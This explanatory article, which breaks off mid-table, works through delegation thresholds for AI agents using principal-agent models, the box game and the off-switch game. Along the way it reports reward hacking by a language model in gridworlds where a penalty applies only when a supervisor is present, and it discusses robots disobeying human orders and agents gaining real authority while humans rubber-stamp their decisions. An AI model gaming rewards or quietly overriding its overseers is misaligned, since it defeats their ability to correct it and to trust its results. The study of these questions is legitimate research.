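# When should an AI agent be granted autonomy? Delegation thresholds in simulated environments

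## What is being compared when an agent is given autonomy?

A person can make a decision herself or hand it to an AI agent, a software system that takes actions toward a goal, such as booking a flight, moving money or steering a robot. The agent may have better information than she does, but it may also pursue something slightly different from what she wants. Researchers study this tradeoff in small simulated environments, where they can set the agent's faults and advantages exactly and look for the point where letting it decide becomes the better choice.

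A woman who needs a flight to a meeting can pick one herself or leave the choice to an agent that has processed every fare rule and delay record but puts more weight on a low price than she does. If she picks, she will miss things the agent would have caught, but the agent will sometimes choose a cheap flight with a six-hour layover that she would have paid more to avoid.

In economists' terms, the *principal* is the human whose interests count and who chooses whether to delegate. The *agent* is the AI system, or a simulated stand-in for one, that may get to decide. *Delegation* means letting the agent's choice take effect without the principal's approval, which is the same as granting it autonomy for that choice. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability.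 The narrower sense is enough for the simulations, which contain nobody to hold accountable. *Oversight* is any arrangement in which a human decides, or can approve, change or block what the agent proposes.

*Misalignment* is the difference between what the agent pursues and what the principal wants. Researchers sometimes express it as a single number, the agent's *bias*, which is the constant amount by which the agent's preferred action, or its valuation of an outcome, differs from the principal's. The *capability gap* is the agent's advantage over the human in information, in skill at choosing, or in available options. Most alignment research tries to reduce misalignment. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that economists instead start with a principal and an agent whose goals already differ. The delegation experiments do the same.

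Misalignment and capability are separate settings, and an agent can have any combination of them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, illustrate this with self-driving cars. A car that takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beachfront road has an alignment problem; a car that takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best one has a capability problem. Their measures of both run from 0 to 1. For alignment they put the principal's and the agent's valuations of all outcomes on a common scale and compute

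alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two valuations),

which gives 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Capability is how far the agent gets from the worst response open to it toward the best, judged by its own goals. If its responses could earn it anything from 0 to 10 and it earns 7, its capability is 0.7. So an agent can score 1 on capability while doing its principal nothing but harm.

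The principal ultimately cares about her *expected payoff*, which is the average result over all cases, valued in her own terms and weighted by probability. If an agent finds her a better flight nine times in ten but strands her overnight the tenth time, whether it is worth using depends on how much she minds a night in an airport.

### Deciding alone, reviewing, delegating

People who argue about autonomy often fail to distinguish three arrangements: the human decides alone, the human reviews what the agent proposes and approves or changes it, or the agent decides alone. A *delegation threshold* is the value of misalignment, capability or risk at which delegation and its alternative are equally good for the principal, so it is defined only once the alternative is specified.

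Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the traveller scores flights from 0 to 100 and averages 60 when she picks alone. A perfectly aligned agent would average 90, and each unit of misalignment lowers that average by 10 points. Reviewing the agent's proposals halves that loss but takes time she values at 8 points, so she averages 82 minus 5 points per unit of misalignment.

| Misalignment | She decides alone | She reviews | The agent decides |
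|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 82 | 90 |
| 1 | 60 | 77 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 67 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 57 | 40 |

Against deciding alone, the delegation threshold is 3. Against review it is 1.6. An agent with a misalignment of 2 therefore passes one test and fails the other, and two researchers could report opposite verdicts on it without disagreeing about a single fact. (Review has a limit of its own: above 4.4 she does better to ignore the agent altogether.)

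The alternative to autonomy also varies. In the delegation model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a person who keeps the decision can either put effort into investigating the specific problem or choose on general knowledge. In both cases the human decides alone, but an agent can much more easily outperform a person who hasn't investigated. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares delegation with a principal who picks the option with the highest expected payoff given her own beliefs. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the baseline is a robot that carries out every human order, including mistaken ones. The paper's main measure, the *autonomy advantage*, is the expected extra reward from letting the robot make its own choice instead of following the human's order.

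Review varies even more. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same moment the human chooses whether to let it go ahead ("trust") or step in ("oversee"). Her correction takes effect only if the agent asked and she chose to oversee, so she cannot stop an agent that plays. Most people would use the word "oversight" both for this arrangement and for the very different one in which a human must approve every proposal.

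Designers of real agents use finer gradations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same scale to rate the risk of agents that organisations build in-house. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and acts together with the agent, while a consultant supplies expertise and preferences to an agent that leads. An approver gives the go-ahead only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor the agent and use an emergency off switch. Operator, approver and observer correspond roughly to deciding, reviewing and delegating, but collaborator and consultant have no close counterpart in the simulations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also lists as an open problem how to keep approvers from disengaging and approving things without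 thought. Simulations leave this problem out unless the simulated reviewer is programmed to lose attention.

Evidence from real people gives reason to doubt that review is a safe middle option. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on humans alone, AI alone and the two together, according to MIT Sloan, Almaatouq's business school. On average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and gains appeared where the humans outperformed the AI, according to the summary in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). A combination that does worse than the better of the two can still do better than the person working alone. These experiments also predate today's agents.

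*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for such results. Its model reverses the roles, so the principal owns a prediction algorithm and the "agent" is a human professional, such as a social worker screening reports of child maltreatment, who has private information and somewhat different priorities. Xu proves that always keeping the human in the loop can produce strictly worse decisions for some cases than a system with no human in it. An experiment therefore has to measure review as a separate arrangement, rather than assume that its results fall between those of the other two.

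The comparison also needs to specify the range of decisions the agent would make. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal needs a near-perfectly aligned agent to delegate every kind of decision. They also find that a quite misaligned agent can still be worth using if the principal delegates only one particular kind.

### The experimental recipe

A complete experiment goes roughly like this:

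1. Fix an environment and the principal's *reward*, a number that records how good each outcome is for her.
2. Build an agent with a set misalignment and a set capability. In practice this means giving it a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The researcher might compute the policy from a slightly wrong reward, or give the agent a piece of information that the human lacks.
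3. Build a simulated human with set errors.
4. Run each arrangement (alone, review, delegation) on the same cases.
5. Score all of them by the principal's reward.
6. Change one setting at a time, hold the rest still, and find where the curves cross.

For step 3, Milli and colleagues use a standard formula in which the simulated human orders an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is what the action is worth to her and β sets how noisy she is. With β close to zero she always orders the best action, and with a very large β she orders at random. If there are two actions and one is worth a point more, she orders the better one about 62% of the time at β = 2 and 88% of the time at β = 0.5. Varying β therefore takes the supervisor from perfect to random and produces clean curves, but the formula leaves out the patterns in real people's mistakes.

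Whichever scoring method researchers use in step 5, the score has to reflect what the principal wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its test environments both a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through text versions of these environments. In one of them, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden performance function. An experimenter who scored delegation by the observed reward would have thought it about twice as good as it was. The prompts did not tell the models what the goal was, so some of that gap may come from ignorance of the rules, but the cause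 doesn't change the principal's payoff.

Few papers carry out all six steps. Herrmann and colleagues work through every possible case by hand, which is better than running a simulation for problems this small. Overman and Bayati fix one unsafe policy and let both players learn when to ask and when to check, so they find a pattern of oversight but no threshold level of misalignment. Sourbut and colleagues vary alignment and capability and score the results by the principals' welfare. But they assume every principal has already delegated in full, so their model has no alternative to compare with delegation and can't produce a threshold.

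### Three kinds of environment

One-shot gambles are the simplest setup. The decision-maker accepts or rejects a single bet, and rejecting pays zero. Herrmann and colleagues describe the bet as opening a box with an unknown sum inside, where the agent gets a hint about the contents and values them a little differently than the principal does. In a similar setup, the agent picks a number and the principal loses the square of its distance from her ideal. Anyone can check the answers by hand, but nothing carries over from one decision to the next, so nobody learns and mistakes don't compound.

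Milli and colleagues use repeated choices with random features. In each round the robot faces 10 possible actions, each described by 10 numbers, its features. For a flight these might be price, legroom, number of stops and so on. The human has a fixed weight for every feature, and the reward of an action is the weighted sum:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀,

with θ for the weights and φ for the features. The computer draws the weights at random once per episode and fresh features every round. The human knows her weights. The robot sees only the features and her orders, and has to work out from those orders what she cares about. Nobody gives this robot a wrong goal. Its misalignment is the error in its estimate, which can shrink as the orders come in, and that makes it a different thing from a fixed bias.

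A gridworld is a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves, collecting rewards and avoiding hazards. In the environments of Leike and colleagues, the board is at most 10 by 10, and the agent steps left, right, up or down. It loses 1 point with every step and, in environments with a goal square, gains 50 for reaching it. A bad early move can rule out good later ones, so the question of who decides arises at every step.

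Overman and Bayati's version, called Lavaland, is a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They first train the agent on a board of dirt paths (−0.1 per step) and grass (−0.2) with a goal worth 10. Then they freeze its policy and put lava on the paths it learned to use. The human can recognise lava but does not know the way to the goal, so when she steps in, the system makes a random safe move. By design, the agent is better at navigating and the human is better at spotting danger. Stepping into lava carries a penalty of 50 points, while asking and overseeing carry a penalty of 0.1 each. Avoiding one lava step therefore offsets 250 steps of both asking and overseeing, so it would be surprising if oversight did not look worthwhile near the lava. The designers chose that ratio, and a different one would change the result.

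### Why researchers use toys, and how few have

Nobody knows how misaligned a real AI agent is, and often nobody knows the right answer either, so it is hard to tell whether delegating was a mistake or bad luck. In a toy environment, the researcher sets the agent's misalignment and can compute the right answer. Leike and colleagues add that simple environments limit confounding factors, meaning other things that could explain a result. Çağatan and Zhao also argue for simple environments, because researchers have found most known examples of reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, after the fact and in large proprietary models, where retraining or controlled intervention is impractical.

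Leike and colleagues regard their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple environment is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. Good behaviour in a gridworld, however, is only weak evidence of good behaviour in anything larger. They also left out a problem that matters a great deal for delegation, how to supervise agents that are hard to supervise, because it was difficult to specify as a gridworld.

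Herrmann and colleagues observe that researchers have put great effort into making AI systems better aligned but much less into working out when a system is aligned *enough* to be given a decision. Only a handful of papers address this question directly by setting misalignment or human error by hand and comparing delegation with a named alternative. They differ in environment, baseline and scoring, so their results can rarely be compared directly. Other papers study related questions. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), for instance, uses theory and simulation to decide where in a chain of AI systems to allocate scarce review. Its formula for how long a system can run unattended overshoots the paper's own simulations by about 20%.

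## How much misalignment is worth accepting from a better-informed agent?

A conference organiser has to order lunches without knowing how many people will turn up. She can guess, or she can let an agent that follows registrations and train delays place the order. The agent estimates attendance better than she does, but it puts more weight on avoiding a shortage, so it always orders ten more lunches than its estimate. Whether she should let it order depends on how those ten extra lunches compare with the errors in her own guesses.

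### The threshold with squared errors

The simplest model of her choice has one unknown number, which economists call the *state* (here, how many people come). The best action equals the state, and the principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the state. Doubling the error therefore quadruples her loss, from 16 for an error of 4 lunches to 64 for an error of 8.

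Suppose her guesses are right on average but scatter around the truth, and call the average of her squared errors V_H, their variance. That is her expected loss if she decides alone. The agent misses by its bias b plus a random error e, which averages zero and has variance V_A. Letting it decide costs her on average

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + V_A,

where E stands for the average over all cases. The middle term disappears because the random errors cancel out. She therefore gains from delegating when

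b² < V_H − V_A.

The right-hand side is the capability gap, which in this model consists entirely of information, and the delegation threshold is its square root. As a made-up example, suppose the organiser's errors in ordering lunches have a standard deviation of 15 and the agent's random errors have one of 5. Then V_H is 225, V_A is 25, and the threshold is √200, or about 14 lunches. The organiser should use an agent that over-orders by 10 on average, because its expected squared error is 125 and hers is 225, but not one that over-orders by 15, which has an expected squared error of 250.

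The usual textbook version puts the state somewhere between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, gives the agent full knowledge of it and gives the human none. The best she can do is to pick the middle, 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. The agent always picks the state plus b, which costs her b². The threshold is

b = 1/√12 ≈ 0.289.

So a principal who knows nothing but the range should accept an agent that overshoots by more than a quarter of it. That is a lot of misalignment, but she gains little from accepting an agent near the threshold. At b = 0.25, the agent removes only a quarter of her loss. Smaller biases do little harm because the loss from bias grows with its square. A bias of 0.05 cancels about 3% of the benefit she gets from the agent's knowledge, and a bias of half the threshold cancels 25%. For the same reason, she needs a variance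 gap four times as large to tolerate twice the bias.

The threshold depends on both the human and the agent. When the agent knows the state exactly, the threshold equals the standard deviation of the human's own errors. If the human knows whether the state lies in the upper or lower half of its range, her error variance is 1/48 and her threshold drops to 0.144. An agent with a bias of 0.2 is therefore not worth using for her, but it is for a human who doesn't know this. If the agent also knows only which half the state is in, her threshold is zero.

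The threshold depends somewhat on how losses are measured. If the principal's loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the uninformed human's average loss is 1/4 and the agent's is b, so the threshold is 0.25. Squared loss can also be the same for a steady small error and a rare large one. An agent that orders exactly the right number of lunches 99 times in 100, and misses by 100 lunches the other time, has the same average squared loss as one that always orders 10 too many. An organiser might well prefer the second agent, since she can plan around ten spare lunches.

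What the principal knows about the range of possible states matters more. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows that the state lies between 0 and 1, but not which values are likely, and who judges each rule by its worst-case expected loss. The paper uses this standard to design limits on the agent's discretion. This reference's own arithmetic applies it to the cruder choice between deciding alone and delegating in full. If the principal decides alone and picks 1/2, her worst-case loss is 1/4, which occurs when the state is 0 or 1. If she delegates to an agent with bias b, her loss is b² whatever the state, so she should delegate up to a bias of 0.5. Judging by the worst case therefore makes her considerably more willing to delegate, at least when she knows the agent's bias and is uncertain only about the state.

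### Where economists got the model

The reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) traces this question to Bengt Holmström's 1978 doctoral dissertation and a chapter he published in 1984. In Holmström's setup, only the agent observes the state. The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. She can delegate fully by permitting every action, or decide alone by permitting only one. Intermediate sets, such as every action up to a fixed limit (capped delegation), often do better than either.

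In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the squared-loss version to AI. They chose squared distance because it measures how wrong an action is, not just whether it is wrong. For example, treatments vary in how well they suit a disease, and software patches vary in how closely they fit a flaw. They say the setting is oversimplified. Its main attraction is that it can be solved with pen and paper.

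The formula b² < V_H − V_A leaves out the principal's option to listen to the agent and still make the decision. Two other economics papers examine that option.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects are so bad that a person who has not investigated would sooner do nothing than pick one blindly. The principal's favourite project would earn her B. The agent's favourite would earn her a fraction of that on average, αB, where α measures how well their interests agree. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability p, and the agent does so with probability q. Leaving out the cost of her own research, she expects

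pB + (1 − p)qαB if she keeps the right to decide, and

qαB + (1 − q)pB if she gives it to the agent.

If the principal keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed. When she is not, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because the proposal is worth something to her and a blind choice is not. If the agent has the right to decide, it picks its own favourite whenever it is informed and otherwise follows her suggestion. Her expected payoff is higher by pq(1 − α)B when she keeps the right. Formal authority makes a difference only when both are informed, because she then prefers her own favourite to the agent's.

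On these terms she would never delegate. Aghion and Tirole's reason for delegating anyway is that q isn't fixed. An agent whom the principal may overrule gains less from investigating, so it puts in less effort. Take B = 100, α = 0.8, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 (again invented numbers). Keeping the decision is worth 74 and delegating is worth 68. If removing the principal's power to overrule made the agent investigate harder and raised q to 0.9, delegating would be worth 77. Any rise in q above 0.8 would make delegating worth more than the 74 from keeping the decision.

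This model also has an alignment threshold. The principal's payoff from delegating can be rewritten as pB + q(α − p)B, so if α is below p, she is worse off when the agent is informed and might as well keep the decision, as Aghion and Tirole point out. The better informed she is, the more agreement she needs before delegation can benefit her. Likewise, in the squared-error model, the better her own guess, the less bias she should accept.

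The paper's argument that delegation encourages effort applies to software only if the agent searches harder when a human can't overrule it. A further reason in the paper, that people accept lower pay for a job in which they have more say, has no obvious counterpart in software either. The remaining reason to delegate is that reviewing decisions takes the principal's attention. For anyone who wants to keep a human in charge of an AI system, the paper's observation about overload may be more useful. A principal with too many decisions under her formal authority investigates few of them and approves the rest unexamined. The agent then has real authority over the unexamined decisions, even though she signs them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system that draws up managers' options and frames the tradeoffs between them can gain real authority while the managers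 keep the formal sign-off. An organisation therefore can't show who made the decisions just by reporting how many of its agents' actions a human approved.

### Delegating or asking for advice

Even if the principal knows that the agent overshoots by exactly ten lunches, she can't reliably remove the bias by asking it for a number, subtracting ten and placing the order herself. That would give her all of the agent's information and none of its bias only if the agent didn't anticipate the subtraction. An agent that wants the extra ten lunches and expects her to subtract ten will ask for twenty extra. She can anticipate that too, and after a few rounds of this reasoning she learns nothing from an exact figure.

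Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a principal does better to delegate a decision to an informed agent than to ask for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Delegating means accepting a decision that reflects the agent's bias, but asking for advice loses information because the agent has a reason to shade what it tells her.

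The standard model of such conversations, which economists call *cheap talk* because messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, shows how much information gets lost. The following example is this reference's own arithmetic. Suppose the state is between 0 and 1 and the agent's bias is 0.1. The agent cannot credibly report the exact state, but it can credibly say whether the state is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The principal responds to each message with the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the state is exactly 0.3, the agent wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below 0.3 it prefers the action that follows "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the one that follows "high", so it tells the truth. At this bias, the agent would exaggerate if the vocabulary were any finer.

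With two messages, the principal's expected loss is b² + 1/48. If she delegates, it is b², so keeping the decision adds 1/48 to her expected loss. The agent can use three messages if its bias is below 1/12, and it can say nothing credible once its bias reaches 1/4. The table gives her expected loss under each arrangement, assuming communication is as informative as the bias allows.

| Agent's bias | She decides alone | She asks, then decides | The agent decides |
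|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Asking the agent for advice is never the best option. When the agent's bias is small, delegation works better, and when the bias is large, the advice carries no information and the principal is left to guess. Delegation therefore beats asking for advice up to a bias of 0.289, the same threshold as when the alternative is deciding alone. Changing the alternative normally moves the threshold, and it stays the same here because of this model's particular form.

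Dessein also examines a veto, where the agent proposes and the principal can refuse. He finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects a refusal has reason to change its proposal, and the principal can lose more from the changed proposals than she gains by refusing the bad ones. This may surprise people who work on AI safety, because a veto looks like a safeguard with no downside. An earlier version of the paper, Dessein (2000), also lists the principal's risk aversion among the factors that affect the benefit of delegating.

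These results hold only if the agent anticipates how its principal will use its message and shades the message accordingly. If an AI agent instead reports its preferred action without anticipating her response, the principal can subtract the known bias and lose nothing, so she should keep the decision however small the bias is. The case for delegating rather than asking is therefore stronger when the agent is strategic, which is also when most people would be least comfortable giving it autonomy. I don't think the economics settles that tension, because in these models the agent's bias is a fixed number b that the principal knows, and the worst a strategic agent can do to her is pull the action too far by b.

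Herrmann and colleagues object to this assumption and treat the bias as uncertain. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with squared losses, a principal who gives an agent full freedom has an expected loss equal to the square of the agent's average bias plus the variance of her beliefs about that bias. If she instead asks an honest agent and subtracts the average bias from its answer, she removes the first term and loses at most the second.

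### The box game

In the squared-error model, any bias increases the expected loss because the agent can always shift its action a little. Many decisions are instead between distinct options, such as whether the organiser books the larger hall, and a slight preference for large halls may never change the booking. The box bet that Herrmann and colleagues use is another small example.

Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She receives the contents if she opens it and nothing if she leaves it shut. Opening is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 on average, so if she decides alone, she always opens it. Before deciding, Bob, the agent, learns one of the two values that are *not* in the box. However, he values opening it at the amount Alice would receive plus a constant n. Leaving the box shut is worth zero to both of them, so a positive n makes Bob too eager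 to open it and a negative n makes him too reluctant.

Bob averages the two values that remain possible, adds n, and opens if the result is above zero.

| Bob learns the box does not hold | It may hold | Average for Alice | Bob opens if n is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | −5.5 |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | −1 | 1 |

Each row is equally likely. With n = 0, Bob opens in the first two cases and refuses in the third, where opening loses money on average. Alice expects (5.5 + 1.5)/3 = 14/6, or about 2.33. Avoiding that one bad bet is the only benefit she gets from Bob's information, and it is worth a third of a point.

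Herrmann and colleagues calculate the outcome for one pair of constants. The results below, which are this reference's own calculations, cover the full range of n.

| Bob's constant n | When Bob opens | Alice's expected payoff | Compared with her own 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | always | 2 | equal |
| −1.5 to 1 | unless he has ruled out 8 | 14/6 ≈ 2.33 | better |
| −5.5 to −1.5 | only if he has ruled out −5 | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 | worse |
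| below −5.5 | never | 0 | worse |

Alice's payoff changes in steps. When n is between −1.5 and 1, Bob makes the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, so his misalignment doesn't reduce her payoff. At n = −1.4 he is already quite reluctant, but she still gets the full 14/6. At n = −1.6 she gets half a point less per box, and Bob has gone from a good agent to a bad one. Someone who tested him at n = −0.5 and again at n = −1.4 would see identical behaviour and could easily conclude that his misalignment doesn't matter.

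However eager Bob is, Alice never does worse than 2, because an agent who always opens the box does what she would have done without him. His information is wasted, but he does no harm. A very reluctant Bob leaves the box shut, so she gets zero. This asymmetry comes from the contents of the box, not from eagerness itself. If the box held a 1 in place of the 8, opening it would lose a third of a point on average, so Alice on her own would leave it shut and get zero. A reluctant Bob would then do no harm, because he would leave it shut too, while a Bob with n above 2 would always open it and lose her that third of a point. A principal therefore has to know what she would have done herself to know which direction of misalignment is dangerous.

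In the case that Herrmann and colleagues work out, Alice does not know whether Bob's constant is +4 or −3, and each is equally likely. The sweep gives 2 for +4 and 11/6 for −3, which average to 23/12, or about 1.92. She should decide for herself, though doing so scores only a twelfth of a point higher on average. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a net score, which compares the size of Bob's errors with the size of his correct choices.

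Averaging Bob's two possible constants would mislead Alice in that case. The average is +0.5, well inside the range where delegating is better, and if she treated him as an agent with a bias of 0.5, she would expect 2.33 and hand over the decision. But Bob is always either too eager to use his information or too reluctant to take a good bet, and these faults don't cancel because they affect different decisions. Changing the odds of each constant wouldn't help, because neither gives her more than 2 and so no mixture of them can.

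### What better information changes

If Bob can see exactly what is in the box and everything else stays the same, he opens it whenever the contents plus n exceed zero (again, this reference's own arithmetic).

| Bob's constant n | When Bob opens | Alice's expected payoff | Compared with her own 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | always | 2 | equal |
| −3 to 5 | if the box holds 3 or 8 | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 | better |
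| −8 to −3 | only if it holds 8 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | better |
| below −8 | never | 0 | worse |

With full knowledge, Alice does better by delegating for any constant between −8 and 5, a range 13 points wide, compared with 2.5 points with the partial hint. The worst agent worth using refuses a sure gain of 3 every time it comes up, but Alice still prefers delegating to him over choosing herself because he never opens a box that holds −5.

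The pair of constants that failed before now passes easily. With n = +4, Bob makes no mistakes. With n = −3, he is indifferent between opening and leaving a box that holds 3. Alice averages 3.67 over the two constants if he opens it and 3.17 if he doesn't. Bob is as misaligned as before, but he has better information, so a preference of the same size changes fewer of his choices.

Giving Bob full knowledge instead of the hint widens the tolerated range about fivefold. It also makes an aligned Bob worth five times as much to Alice (a gain of 5/3 over her own payoff, instead of 1/3). Under the first model's square-root rule, which applies to squared errors, a fivefold gain in information would have multiplied the tolerated bias by only √5, or about 2.2. In a yes-or-no choice, the tolerated bias depends on how far the values Bob bases his decision on lie from zero. With the hint, these are averages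 such as −1 and 1.5, and a small constant bias can change their sign. With full knowledge they are −5, 3 and 8, and changing their sign takes a much larger bias.

Information, like misalignment, matters only if it changes a choice. Another small example from Herrmann and colleagues has two equally likely states and two options, each of which pays 1 in its matching state and −1 in the other. On her own, Alice expects 0 whichever option she picks. An agent that shares her values is 80% sure of the first state when it holds and 90% sure of the second when that one holds. The agent therefore always picks the right option, and Alice expects 1 from delegating, the same as if the agent were certain of the state.

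A third example in the paper involves bets on rain. A ticket costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and Alice thinks rain has a probability of one half. The agent is better informed but underconfident. When it puts rain at 60%, rain is certain, and when it puts rain at 40%, there will be none. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys only when it will rain, which beats anything Alice can do alone. At every other price, it does what she would have done. At 0.9, for example, it mistakenly refuses a ticket that is sure to win, but Alice would have refused it too. She can delegate all such bets without ever doing worse than she would alone, even though she would disagree with some of the agent's choices if she knew its beliefs.

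These results depend on knowing which decisions will come up. Any constant other than zero, however small, changes Bob's choice for some box. If n is 0.5 and he knows the box holds −0.25, he opens it and Alice loses. This is the intuition behind the theorem that delegating every kind of decision takes near-perfect alignment. The ranges in the tables are wide because the box can hold only three values, with large gaps between them. A principal who has measured a safe range for one set of boxes can't assume it applies to another, and an agent that can reach more boxes than she can will meet some she has never seen.

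The box game also differs from Dessein's model on whether the principal should keep the final say. Suppose Bob only recommends, Alice decides, and his recommendation takes her no time. When Bob has the partial hint and n lies between −1.5 and 1, she follows his advice and gets the full 14/6. When n lies between −5.5 and −1.5, he advises against opening in two cases out of three, although the box is still worth a quarter of a point on average in those cases. She opens it anyway and gets 2 instead of 11/6. When n is below −5.5, she ignores him and gets 2 instead of nothing. She never does worse than under delegation, and she does much better when Bob is very reluctant. Dessein's principal loses by keeping control because she has to choose from a range of actions and the agent's biased advice obscures the detail she needs. Alice needs only a yes or a no, which Bob can give her with no loss of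 information. She does, however, have to know roughly how biased he is to tell when to ignore him.

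## When does a robot do better by overruling a fallible human?

In the box game, Alice lacks information but always picks the best option given what she knows. Real people also misread screens, get tired and order things they regret. Even an agent that knows no more about the world than its principal can therefore outperform her by correcting her mistakes, if it can tell them apart from preferences it hasn't learned yet. Most papers on this problem call the agent a robot, whether or not it has a body.

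### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action, worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to maximize her payoff.

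If the human always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever U could have either sign. This holds even if the robot is almost certain its action is good.

Human error weakens the case for waiting. As a made-up example, suppose a robot wants to rebook a flight, which is worth 3 points to the traveller with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 on average. Waiting for a perfect traveller is worth 2.1. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

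2.1 × (1 − e) − 1.5 × e,

which is more than 0.6 as long as e is below 42%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the change is good, the limit falls to 8%. A confident robot should therefore defer only to a reliable human, while an unsure one can gain from a human who is wrong two times in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of the first case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

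In the paper, the human's error rate depends on the stakes. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β again measures how noisy she is. At β = 2 she wrongly blocks an action worth 3 about 18% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −5 about 8% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is the better choice when

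σ² × S > |μ| × P(C).

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. A human who presses the switch at random has an S of zero, so the robot gains nothing from her.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating this uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

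### Learning from orders that may be wrong

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot learns the human's weights from her orders. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of the weights and takes the action that scores best on that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

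Two quantities describe the result. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot does what she ordered at step n:

Oₙ = P(robot's action = order).

The autonomy advantage is

Δₙ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)],

where R is the reward to the human. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same letter Δ for the robot's incentive to *defer*, so the two papers' graphs run in opposite directions.) An order that the robot follows adds nothing to the advantage, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

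Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal robot never has a negative advantage. This robot starts with the correct probabilities for the human's weights, has an exact model of how noisy her orders are, and acts on the average of the weights given all her orders. The robot can always carry out her latest order, which is also evidence about her weights. It disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward given that evidence, so on average disobeying can't leave her worse off.

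They also prove that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, every order she gives, including the latest, is the best action under all the weights the robot still considers possible, so it has no reason to disobey. If she does err, the robot's estimate of the weights eventually becomes good enough to catch her mistakes. In the long run, it obeys only when she orders the best action, and the autonomy advantage approaches the full reward her mistakes would have lost.

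The robot can outperform its only teacher because it combines evidence from many orders. Suppose, in another invented example, that a traveller always values an aisle seat one point above a window seat but sometimes presses the wrong button. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to both preferences, its best policy is to book whichever seat she has ordered more often, including today. The table compares a traveller with β = 2, who orders the right seat 62% of the time, with one at β = 5, who does so 55% of the time.

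| Orders so far | Robot is right (β = 2) | Autonomy advantage (β = 2) | Robot is right (β = 5) | Autonomy advantage (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0 | 55% | 0 |
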